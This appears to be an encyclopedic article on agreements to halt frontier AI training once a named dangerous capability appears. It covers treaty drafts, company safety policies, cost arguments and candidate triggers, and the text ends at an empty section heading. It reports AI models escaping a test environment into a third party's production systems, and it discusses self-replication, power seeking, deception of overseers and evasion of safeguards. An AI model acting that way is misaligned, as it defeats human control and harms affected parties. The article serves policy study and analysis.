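# Capability-triggered conditional halts on frontier AI training

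## What a conditional halt is

A capability-triggered conditional halt is an agreement between companies or states that they will all stop training the most advanced AI systems once any system has a dangerous ability named in advance. Until then, they may keep training. No such agreement binds any state today. Researchers have published designs for one since 2023, and in July 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support work on the tools that any deliberate slowdown would need.

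### Frontier training, compute and evaluations

A developer trains an AI model, the program behind a chatbot or software agent, by running huge amounts of text and other data through it and adjusting billions of internal numbers to improve its output. Frontier training means training a model to match or exceed the most capable models built so far.

Training consists of arithmetic on specialised chips, and the amount of arithmetic is called compute. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one simple calculation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and the European Union's AI Act puts general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP in a category of "systemic risk" (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025, *International Agreements on AI Safety*). If 10,000 chips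 each performed 10¹⁵ operations a second without a break, they would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 116 days.

Many proposals for regulating AI start from compute, because more training compute tends to produce a more capable model and inspectors can count chips. But compute gives only a rough estimate of what a particular model can do. A dangerous-capability evaluation tries to measure this directly. Testers give the model a hazardous task, or a safe stand-in for one, and score the result.

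In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky considers how to test whether a model could coach a novice in making a biological or chemical weapon. The ideal experiment would give determined amateurs basic equipment and the model, then compare their success at producing and releasing a weapon with that of a control group without the model. Nobody can run that experiment. A workable approximation has people attempt laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless pathogen, but it is slow and expensive. Most evaluations at the time were much simpler, often just questions about biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on them probably cannot replace an expert adviser, but one that does well may be dangerous or may just be good at biology questions.

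### The five steps

Suppose two states, A and B, both have companies training frontier models. They agree to halt frontier training when a model can do the work of a typical frontier AI researcher unaided. They worry that such a model could design and train its own successors faster than people could understand or control them. Carrying out this agreement involves five steps: condition, finding, declaration, halt and release.

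The *condition* is the event that triggers the halt, and the one-sentence version leaves most of it undefined. "The work" could mean writing code to a colleague's specification, or it could include choosing which question to study and noticing that a result is wrong. "Unaided" needs a rule on how much instruction a person may give before the model counts as aided. In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published research arguing that Claude already wrote the large majority of the code going into the company's codebase, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). State A might read that as a sign that the condition nearly holds. State B could reasonably reply that coding is only part of a researcher's job.

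Now suppose a company in State B trains a new model, testers give it a batch of research projects, and it completes most of them. Somebody has to judge whether the model satisfies the condition. This technical judgement is the *finding*, and it can be wrong in two ways. It can be a false alarm, which stops training over a capability that no model has, or a missed trigger, which lets training continue when the capability is present.

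The *declaration* is the official act that gives a finding legal effect, since a finding alone does not idle any data centres. The two states could have the declaration follow automatically within days of any positive finding, or they could leave the decision to a joint council on which each has a vote. This choice matters a good deal because a government may fully accept a technical report and still prefer not to act on it.

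The next step is the *halt*. Companies in State A have to stop too, even though the model that satisfied the condition came from State B. The agreement has to specify which training runs end, how quickly, and what may continue, such as the use of models already on the market. The last step is *release*, when the halt is lifted under a rule based on a fixed date, a vote, or evidence that developers can now control systems of this kind. If the states leave that rule out, the halt has no agreed end and will probably last until one of them loses patience.

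### Arrangements that resemble it

An unconditional moratorium halts development from the outset. For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would have a coalition led by the United States and China restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous lines of research until development can proceed without catastrophic risk. Its condition determines when developers may resume, whereas the condition in the two-state agreement determines when they must stop.

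A fixed compute cap forbids training above a certain size, whatever the resulting model can do. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty, one of those that Scholefield and colleagues review, would prohibit all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Size is much easier to check than ability, but a cap based on size can ban harmless models and allow dangerous ones. It also becomes outdated as better algorithms get the same ability from less compute. Under the global cap that Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil propose, treaty members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to reset the limit. A conditional halt can also use compute, for instance to decide which models to test, but whether training stops depends on the test results.

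Under a release licence, a developer may not put a model on the market until a regulator approves it, much as aviation authorities certify a type of aircraft before it carries passengers. In 2026, Anthropic proposed government testing in the style of the US Federal Aviation Administration, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Each licence covers one model, and refusing it to one company does not stop another. Licensing at release also comes too late to address risks that arise earlier. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One was an internal research prototype that OpenAI, by its own account, never intended to release, so a regulator who examined only products would have had no reason to review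 it. Robert Trager and colleagues have proposed licences for large training runs, which would close that gap, though developers would still need permission in advance.

The closest existing arrangement is a company's own safety policy. In 2024, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorted models into four levels of risk and barred further development of any model that remained at the top level, "critical", after safeguards. This is a conditional halt with a single party. The company writes the condition, runs the tests, judges whether the condition has been met and decides how to respond, and its competitors have no obligations to it. The Hugging Face breach tested this arrangement. Nolan reported at the end of July that several outside safety experts believed the episode might have crossed the "critical" threshold, and that OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had.

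### From coordinated pausing to a draft treaty

The earliest detailed scheme of this kind was one for companies. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), proposed that frontier developers act together in the following way:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Each time a model fails a set of these tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
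3. The other developers receive notice of the discovery and pause related work of their own.
4. Developers study the capability and put safety precautions in place.
5. Work resumes only once it reaches agreed safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett's scheme already has most of the parts of a conditional halt, including a rule for release, which many later proposals neglect. It has no separate declaration because one developer's notice to the others serves that purpose. Alaga and Schuett described four versions of increasing force: voluntary pausing under public pressure, an agreement among developers, a single auditor who tests everyone's models, and a legal duty. Only under the legal duty could a government compel a developer to stop.

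A broader idea, called if-then commitments, gained support in 2024. A group including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio recommended them in *Science*, and Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment set out the general form: if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if necessary to have them ready. Karnofsky calls X the tripwire capability. In the weapons example, the developer may deploy a model with this capability only where a determined user would reliably fail to get the dangerous advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it.

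In Karnofsky's version, a company that crosses the capability threshold is normally expected to strengthen its protections, and it pauses only if they aren't ready in time. A conditional halt is stricter because every developer must stop, however well prepared it believes it is. Karnofsky was writing mostly about voluntary promises. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published fairly detailed ones by then, and sixteen companies had announced that they would have broadly similar frameworks by early 2025. The primer also treats these promises as prototypes for rules that regulators might one day enforce.

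The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, applied the idea to states in late 2024 with its Conditional AI Safety Treaty. The signatories, including at least the United States and China, would agree to halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several governments have set up to test advanced models, would set that threshold. The halt would not apply to narrow systems for tasks like climate modelling, or to general systems whose developers could show a regulator that the yearly risk of losing control was below a small limit, such as the 0.002% the Observatory suggested.

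Scholefield and colleagues worked this up into a list of provisions the following year. Their treaty would cover civilian and military models alike, and its main parts are these:

- The institutes set a compute threshold, and revise it over time. Development above it comes under regulation, with no exemption for an international research laboratory.
- Public testers with access to a model's inner workings evaluate it during development, at intervals that the institutes approve. The institutes may also require a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that risk stays below a set level.
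- Accredited private auditors check each developer's security and its management of risk.
- Companies that rent out computing power report how much their customers use.
- Inspectors and monitors follow the chips, through customs and sales records, remote sensing of data centres and visits on site.
- If the institutes determine that a model poses an unacceptable risk, the states concerned make sure that its development pauses.

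The last provision is the conditional part, and it is narrower than in the 2024 version. The Observatory first described a halt to all potentially unsafe training in every signatory country, but in the 2025 text the pause applies to the model that failed. A rival whose similar model is a few weeks behind and has not yet passed its own tests could apparently keep training. The grounds for a pause, however, have widened from loss of control to include other malfunctions and malicious use. The treaty now looks more like continuous supervision with a power to stop training than a single trigger that stops everyone. It has no separate declaration step, since the states' duty follows directly from what the institutes determine. The list contains no rule for ending a pause.

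### The employees' letter

*Pacing the Frontier* came out in July 2026 and had 1,386 signatures in a later count. The signers include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They write that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. In a single sentence, they ask the US government to support international work on the technical means and institutions needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

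The letter contains no threshold, no proposal for who would judge one, and no call for any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but want the option later. The Center for American Progress observes that the letter leaves the pacing mechanisms undefined. A conditional halt would fit the request, but a general speed limit would fit it equally well. Some signers go a little further in their personal comments. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, would like the laboratories to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government is involved. Ilya Sutskever, who heads Safe Superintelligence, thinks the effort can work only if it is international and warns that a bad implementation could make things worse.

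Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued instead that developers must slow the improvement of their models immediately so that work on the risks can keep up. This slowdown would not depend on a trigger.

### What states have agreed to

As of early December 2026, no binding international agreement requires anyone to halt AI training when a capability appears. The first legally binding treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's framework convention, had 21 signatories in June. Its purpose is to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2026), which is a separate matter from pausing frontier training.

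Every serious version of a conditional halt requires the participation of the United States and China, which have so far only reached the stage of talks. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Wu reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The two governments could one day use such a channel to report that a model had met a condition for a halt. As of mid-November, they had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The Institute for Progress, a think tank, has recommended that Washington use the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and to prepare ways of verifying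 them.

Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent mentioned no limit on training, and said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

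## Why wait for a capability to appear before halting

Under a conditional halt, the parties keep training towards a danger they have already named. If a capability is bad enough to stop for, it seems odd not to stop well before anyone gets near it. The case for waiting rests on four premises:

1. A halt is costly if the danger is absent.
2. Rivals can agree on a future catastrophe to avoid more easily than on how fast to go today.
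3. People can see the dangerous capability before it does serious harm.
4. The parties will obey when the trigger is met.

Waiting is attractive because halting is costly and agreeing on a speed is difficult. But it is safe only if people notice the capability in time and then stop. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, defends a similar idea he calls "building the brakes". In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) finds a strong case for having the option to restrain AI if better evidence shows that safety requires it, but he is much less sure that rival states could make such restraint work.

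### What a halt costs

A halt delays whatever good a safe AI would do. Carlsmith offers a way to weigh that loss. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people, or 0.75%, die each year. Suppose that a safe superintelligence, an AI far better than people at all intellectual work, would end those deaths. A year's delay then gives the average living person a 0.75% chance of dying before it arrives. For that person, the delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by more than 0.75 percentage points. For civilisation as a whole, a smaller reduction would justify the delay, because Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes, such as nuclear war, at about 0.1%. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who built an earlier version of this model, uses a personal risk of 2.5% a year and concludes that people now alive should want a slowdown of a few years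 at most.

The same arithmetic supports halting now if the risk is high enough. If the chance of catastrophe is 10% and a year of safety research would reduce it to 8%, a one-year halt gains two percentage points and loses 0.75. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute reasons roughly this way in its draft *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It concedes that the halt would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead and impose costs on industry and financial markets. It accepts these losses because many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%. If the total risk were only 1%, a one-year halt that removed half of it would gain people alive today half a point, less than the 0.75 they would lose.

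In Carlsmith's model, the most important factor is how fast the risk falls during the delay. This gives a better argument for waiting than cost alone, since a year of research may achieve more later on. Amodei argued in September that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. The models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof argues more generally that efforts count for more the closer developers are to the dangerous capability, but admits that developers may not know they are close.

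Amodei thinks that current models are "an almost endless gold mine" of insight and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. An advocate of halting now could agree with both claims, which makes Amodei's argument awkward for anyone who still wants to wait. Yet *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and it is possible to build it safely. It adds in brackets that if Anthropic ever came to believe differently, "we would stop".

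That remark is itself a small conditional halt, which applies to one company and depends on that company's own belief. Amodei doesn't name a test result that would change the belief or an outsider who could declare that it should change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts the claim about safety without arguing for it. The objection is fair, because the other two reasons would justify very little without that claim. Amodei does support a government power to block a particular training run that presents an unacceptable risk to the public, so the disagreement with a conditional halt is narrower than the word "undesirable" suggests, and concerns whether everyone should stop when one model proves dangerous.

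### Agreeing in advance

Recent statements by AI companies fit the idea that people agree on what to avoid before they agree on how fast to proceed. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that on 30 November 2026 OpenAI's leaders argued for shared limits on how far AI may outstrip human intelligence, with companies proving their safeguards before they cross each new threshold. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI.

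Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help to build its successors, and committed Anthropic to 14 days as an experiment. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström considered the commitment extremely small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he calculates that if six more generations of models separate us from an AI that nobody can stop, six 14-day waits would delay it by 84 days.

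States might be able to agree in advance for a reason that Carlsmith takes from game theory. People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Carlsmith argues that it may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate as long as it expects the other to. Take these illustrative figures from the essay:

- If your country builds superintelligence first, the chance of extinction is 50%, and otherwise you shape the world order.
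- If your rival builds it first, the chance is 60%, and otherwise your rival shapes the world order.
- If neither side rushes, the chance falls to 10%, and the resulting order lies somewhere between the two.

A government that values its own preferred order at 1 and extinction at 0 does better to rush if its rival rushes, because rushing then brings a lower risk and a better world. If its rival holds back, rushing is worth 0.5 and holding back is worth 0.9 times the value of the compromise order, so holding back is better whenever the government values the compromise at more than about 0.56. Two governments in this position each need assurance that the other will hold back, but neither has to make a sacrifice for the other.

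Both governments, however, have to believe the figures. Carlsmith points out that a government that thinks the danger isn't real will race regardless and won't want an agreement to slow down. A conditional halt has some advantage here, because a sceptical government can sign it expecting that the trigger will never be met. But if a government expects to give up nothing by signing, its signature is poor evidence of what it will do when the time comes. Governments that disagreed about whether AI is dangerous will then disagree about whether the trigger has been met, and by that point one side may be well ahead.

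The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, thinks the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland (2026) sets out this view in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The pause is meant to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious. Under this proposal, American developers would resume only if the talks fail and China seems determined to race, and then as slowly as they can without losing. Lifland thinks a domestic slowdown cannot be enough, because making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead will last.

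Stopping first would be a more convincing signal than promising to stop later, but it would use up the American lead while the talks went on. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. Whether stopping first is worth losing the lead depends largely on whether China's leaders would see the pause as an invitation to negotiate or as a chance to get ahead, which nobody outside Beijing knows.

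### Seeing the danger in time

Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h near the Grand Canyon in dense fog. He interpreted Amodei's first essay as a proposal to slow to 50 km/h, but revised that to 85 after reading the second. He argues that the driver needs to stop, because neither speed helps someone who doesn't know where the edge is.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute also argues that researchers cannot reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability, and that nobody knows what scale of training would produce one. Its draft agreement therefore sets low limits. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Some models that existed in 2025 had already exceeded the upper limit, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

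The institute also objects that a test can find a capability only in a model that already exists. Stopping further training does not make that model harmless, because its owner can still run it and a thief can copy it. Governments would then have to control the use of AI as well as its training, which requires more intrusive inspection. If the model can do AI research, it could also find more efficient training methods that make up for limits on hardware.

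Defenders of a conditional halt can reply that the parties can choose an earlier, less dangerous ability as the trigger, leaving a safety margin before the catastrophic one. The margin needed depends on how quickly the parties can stop and whether tests detect the earlier ability at all. In Häggström's picture, the parties are betting that they will see the edge early enough to stop before reaching it.

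Events in 2026 give this bet some support. Amodei wrote in June that many safety advocates, including Anthropic, had concentrated on measures that preserved options for a fast reaction later, such as transparency laws and export controls on chips. He wrote that the evidence then became "undeniable", above all when Claude Mythos Preview showed that frontier AI posed real risks to cybersecurity. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July was another warning that came before any catastrophe. Amodei notes that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of AI agents could take over much of the internet.

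Warnings can arrive before disaster without anybody halting. After both warnings, Amodei went from asking for options to asking for a slower pace, and other company leaders backed the call. Eleven weeks after the September essay, VandeHei and Allen counted no new laws and no real enforcement. A trigger written down beforehand might have forced a decision, which is perhaps the best argument for having one, but it might also have described a different kind of incident from those that occurred.

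### Obeying when the trigger is met

A conditional halt takes effect when compliance is difficult, because one party has just acquired an extraordinarily valuable technology and the others badly want to catch up. Carlsmith's stag hunt is somewhat reassuring, since a government that believes the finding that triggered the halt has its own reasons to hold back. But a government that doubts the finding needs to know that others will catch it if it cheats.

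Cheating is difficult because the supply of chips for frontier training depends on a few companies, and the data centres that house them are hard to hide. Carlsmith suggests that states could build approved data centres where rivals can easily attack them, so that each side has a remedy if the other expels inspectors. That might reassure both sides, but it also makes the threat of war part of the agreement.

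A halt's main weakness is that algorithms can keep improving. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. If the leader stops and this trend continues, a developer that violates the halt with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. A halt would probably slow the trend by reducing the compute available for experiments, but AI that does research could speed it up. Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, but doubts that it could do so for decades.

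The four premises also leave out algorithmic progress, which makes a halt harder to enforce the longer states wait. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If a halt begins four years from now, inspectors will have to find clusters of chips about 80 times smaller than they would today to guard against the same capability. By then, more chips will have spread around the world, and some governments may have built secret facilities. States can reduce this problem by counting chips and placing inspectors long before any trigger is met, but they would then bear much of the expense and intrusion of a halt from the beginning, so waiting saves less than it first appears to.

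Carlsmith also describes several ways restraint can do harm even when everyone obeys. One problem arises when the parties want to resume training. Within a country, a company can show its methods to a regulator that doesn't compete with it, but rival states have no such neutral body. If the United States had to prove to an international panel that its next model was safe, it would fear that its secrets were going straight to a hidden Chinese programme. States could avoid the leak by merging their projects or letting one dominant power decide for all of them, but either would concentrate a dangerous amount of power. Restraint could also hand an advantage to authoritarian governments, and a badly judged halt could provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. A false alarm under a conditional halt would be an obvious way to cause such a backlash.

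For these reasons Carlsmith prefers ongoing restraint, with a real way to approve each further step in capability, to a single long pause. Carlsmith also warns against requiring something like a formal proof of safety before work resumes, because humanity still faces other risks during the delay. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft suggests conditions close to Carlsmith's, including a multi-year record of solving alignment problems (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend).

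### Who gains from a halt

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established companies shape for their own benefit. VandeHei and Allen report the reasoning that assessments, audits and evaluators are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially a company whose product is a single family of models, and that they don't work for the many small custom models businesses now use. Sacks had already told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

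In September, Sacks had also answered the companies' request for coordination by telling them to slow down by themselves, without a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and without an approval process that would replace product liability (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

Karpf (2026) shares the administration's suspicion despite favouring regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive, Amodei, called for a slower one. Amodei had written that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A rival trying to catch up would object to this because it would preserve Anthropic's lead.

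The point about fixed costs is a fairly weak objection to a conditional halt. If the agreement defines the frontier narrowly, a halt on frontier training does not affect small companies that adapt existing models. VandeHei and Allen add that small models carry their own risks, particularly those that anyone can download and modify, but those risks need different rules. A more serious worry is that a halt preserves the leaders' advantage, because they can go on selling the best models while nobody is allowed to train a better one. The company whose model triggered the halt may profit most from it, unless the agreement also restricts the use of that model.

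Sacks's alternative also has a gap, because a company that slows down alone gets only as much time as its lead allows, while its competitors continue to create the risk it was worried about. Häggström thinks a company should stop anyway, because anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it. Few companies are likely to accept that, which is why the proposals repeatedly include rules that bind all of them. The companies' self-interest is a good reason to keep them from writing the trigger or judging whether it has been met, but it doesn't settle whether the danger is real.

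### A slow capability and a sudden one

In the earlier example, states A and B agreed to halt when a model can do the work of a typical frontier AI researcher unaided. If that ability grows slowly, models might complete a fifth of the test projects one year, a third the next, and then half. Both governments can follow the results, train inspectors and rehearse the halt. Waiting works well in this case because each year of continued training brings benefits and better models to study, and nobody is taken by surprise.

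Even so, slow growth has no natural stopping point. Amodei describes the use of AI to improve AI as a broad spectrum, from mundane work such as filtering data to models that build their successors without human involvement. Each step looks much like the one before, so a company can always argue that its latest model is only slightly better than one that everybody tolerated. A and B would need to set the pass mark while it is still far off and neither knows whose model will reach it first.

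Now suppose that a company in State B finds a much more efficient way to train, as happened with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, according to an estimate that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute cites. That is roughly two years of ordinary progress from one idea. The company's next model passes the capability threshold by a wide margin. The company keeps the model private and uses it to help develop the next one. State A learns of it months later, if at all, since the company has every incentive to keep quiet.

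VandeHei and Allen write that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think the strongest models in internal use have become too dangerous to release, and that some want their company to stop training such models. On 30 November Anthropic chose to disclose that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but the ability existed inside the company before the public knew of it.

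If a capability appears suddenly, the argument for waiting fails when outsiders test only finished products. It can still hold if evaluators work inside the companies and examine models during training, as Amodei proposes. A compulsory waiting period after training ends would also help, because it does not depend on anyone noticing the danger. Lifland welcomes the idea but estimates that even 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by only about two months. The AI Futures Project would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, which would apply whether or not anyone has recognised what the newest model can do.

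## Dangerous capabilities proposed as triggers

In the example so far, states A and B agree to halt training once an AI can do the work of an AI researcher. Published proposals include at least four other abilities that could trigger a halt: copying itself and surviving without human help, helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out large-scale cyberattacks, and deceiving the people who oversee it. Most of the definitions come from scientists' statements and company safety policies. Few were written as rules for a general halt, so A and B could borrow them but would have to decide for themselves what happens once a model meets one.

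### Red lines statements

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, or IDAIS, are meetings of leading scientists from China, the West and elsewhere. Their best-known list, the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, came out of Beijing in March 2024. It proposed five "red lines" that no AI system should cross: autonomous replication or improvement, power seeking, assisting weapon development, cyberattacks, and deception. The signatories include the Turing Award winners Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, according to the group's page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. The signatories presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who reacted with enthusiasm, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, but promised nothing.

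IDAIS wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds, and to let developers into global markets only if their home country's rules passed an international audit. A later IDAIS proposal, described in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, would have developers show their own authorities that their systems will not cross the lines.

The 2025 *Global Call for AI Red Lines* is less useful for drafting a trigger because it lists broad risks, such as engineered pandemics and mass unemployment, without naming any capability that would count as crossing a line. It urges governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026, but with less than a month left, no such agreement exists.

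The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models is somewhat more specific. Signatories must assess four risks (weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation), but each company defines its own levels, so exact thresholds have to be found in company policies. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its practices fit the code and a Californian law, and said its own Preparedness Framework remained the foundation.

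### Automating AI research

Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that automated AI research could make every other threat it covers develop very quickly, in addition to the runaway improvement that A and B warn about. This capability is a better trigger for a training halt than the other candidates because the harm comes through training the next model. A halt would not stop someone from getting advice on a weapon from a model that already exists.

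Under the July 2026 version of the policy, a model can meet the threshold in two ways. The first is to "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that probably comes from automating research. This requires Anthropic to see or expect capabilities advancing at twice the rate they did without much help from AI. Automation must also be a plausible cause of much of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further.

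Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. Suppose that in an ordinary year developers use three times as much compute as the year before, and their algorithms become three times as efficient. The effective scale of training then grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9 in one year and 81 in two, so the rate of progress has doubled only if it grows 81-fold in a single year.

Suppose AI researchers make algorithms nine times as efficient in one year, instead of the usual two, while a chip shortage stops compute from growing. Total growth is 9 × 1 = 9, the same as before. Overall progress looks ordinary even though AI has doubled the pace of algorithmic research, which is much of what A and B feared. A question of this kind came up in discussions of the policy, and in July Anthropic decided that the threshold is not crossed, because a slowdown elsewhere might keep cancelling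 out AI's contribution. Even if the shortage ended, yearly growth would rise only to 27, or a year and a half of ordinary progress, which would still not meet the threshold. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The other route also has a gap, because a model that does everything except choose which questions to study does not substitute for the *entire* research staff, even if ten people could do the work of a thousand with its help.

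Anthropic used to have a lower threshold, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. On 10 February 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy, and the current table has no entry-level threshold. Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with milder requirements. A and B would want at least one, since a halt that begins when a company can already replace its whole research staff leaves very little safety margin.

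### Copying itself and surviving without help

Under the first Beijing red line, no AI should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". IDAIS applies this to creating new systems of similar or greater ability as well as to making exact copies. The worry is that switching off one data centre would not stop a program that can find computing power and install itself elsewhere.

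A company might let an AI agent rent cloud servers and start as many helper agents as a job requires. The helpers run on the same model, so the agent is copying itself. An employee approved the job but not the individual copies, and gave no assistance. If "explicit approval" must cover each copy, the wording forbids a convenient and fairly ordinary way of using agents. But if approving the job is enough, the wording allows a system to spread widely on one vague permission.

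The phrase "able to" is also a problem, because the same model might easily copy itself from a poorly protected computer but fail completely on a well-protected one. A company could then cross the threshold, or drop back below it, by changing its security without doing any training.

Companies have moved away from using autonomous replication as a trigger. Anthropic's 2023 policy treated it as grounds for stronger safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic reduced it to a checkpoint that prompts further testing, because it had decided that the abilities it first had in mind did not justify those safeguards. The present table leaves it out. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that OpenAI made self-replication a "research" category in April 2025, along with hiding abilities and evading safeguards. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced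 AI capabilities* says this is because researchers either understand these areas poorly or lack good enough tests for them.

That is a reasonable ground for a company not to bind itself, but it means neither company has a firm threshold for this ability. Scholefield and colleagues note that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* lists it among the abilities most closely tied to losing control.

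### Helping non-experts make weapons

Anthropic's basic weapons threshold covers AI that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them. The weapons must have "serious potential for catastrophic damages". The threshold is meant to prevent a large increase in the number of people who could carry out such an attack.

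This threshold measures what the model adds to a person's ability, which researchers call uplift. A model that could do nothing dangerous alone can still meet it. Whether a model meets it also depends on the person being helped. Suppose that a determined graduate has a 1% chance of succeeding without the model and a 3% chance with it. The model has tripled each such person's chance of success, but 97 in 100 still fail. Karnofsky's tripwire for the Carnegie Endowment requires that the person end up with a "substantial chance" of success, so this model would probably not trip it. Under Anthropic's wording, it is defensible either to count this as significant help or not to.

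Uplift also needs a baseline. If testers compare each model only with the one before it, a series of small improvements could add up to an expert weapons adviser without any single model helping "significantly". Anthropic addresses this in a second threshold, which covers new kinds of weapon whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19. To meet it, the AI must "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is currently the bottleneck. Anthropic's example is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, for whom the model replaces one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. As a baseline, Anthropic suggests what the team could have done in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A treaty could easily adopt the same approach. The Beijing line, which forbids AI that would "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons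 of mass destruction", does not specify a baseline or a type of actor.

Some models are already in this range. OpenAI gave ChatGPT Agent its second-highest rating, "high", for biological risk in July 2025, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Anthropic already has the protections its basic threshold requires, including filters that block dangerous answers and security against model theft. Neither company stopped training because of this risk. That choice makes some sense for this danger, because a novice can get help from a model only through a product or a stolen copy, and safeguards can cover both.

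### Large-scale cyberattack

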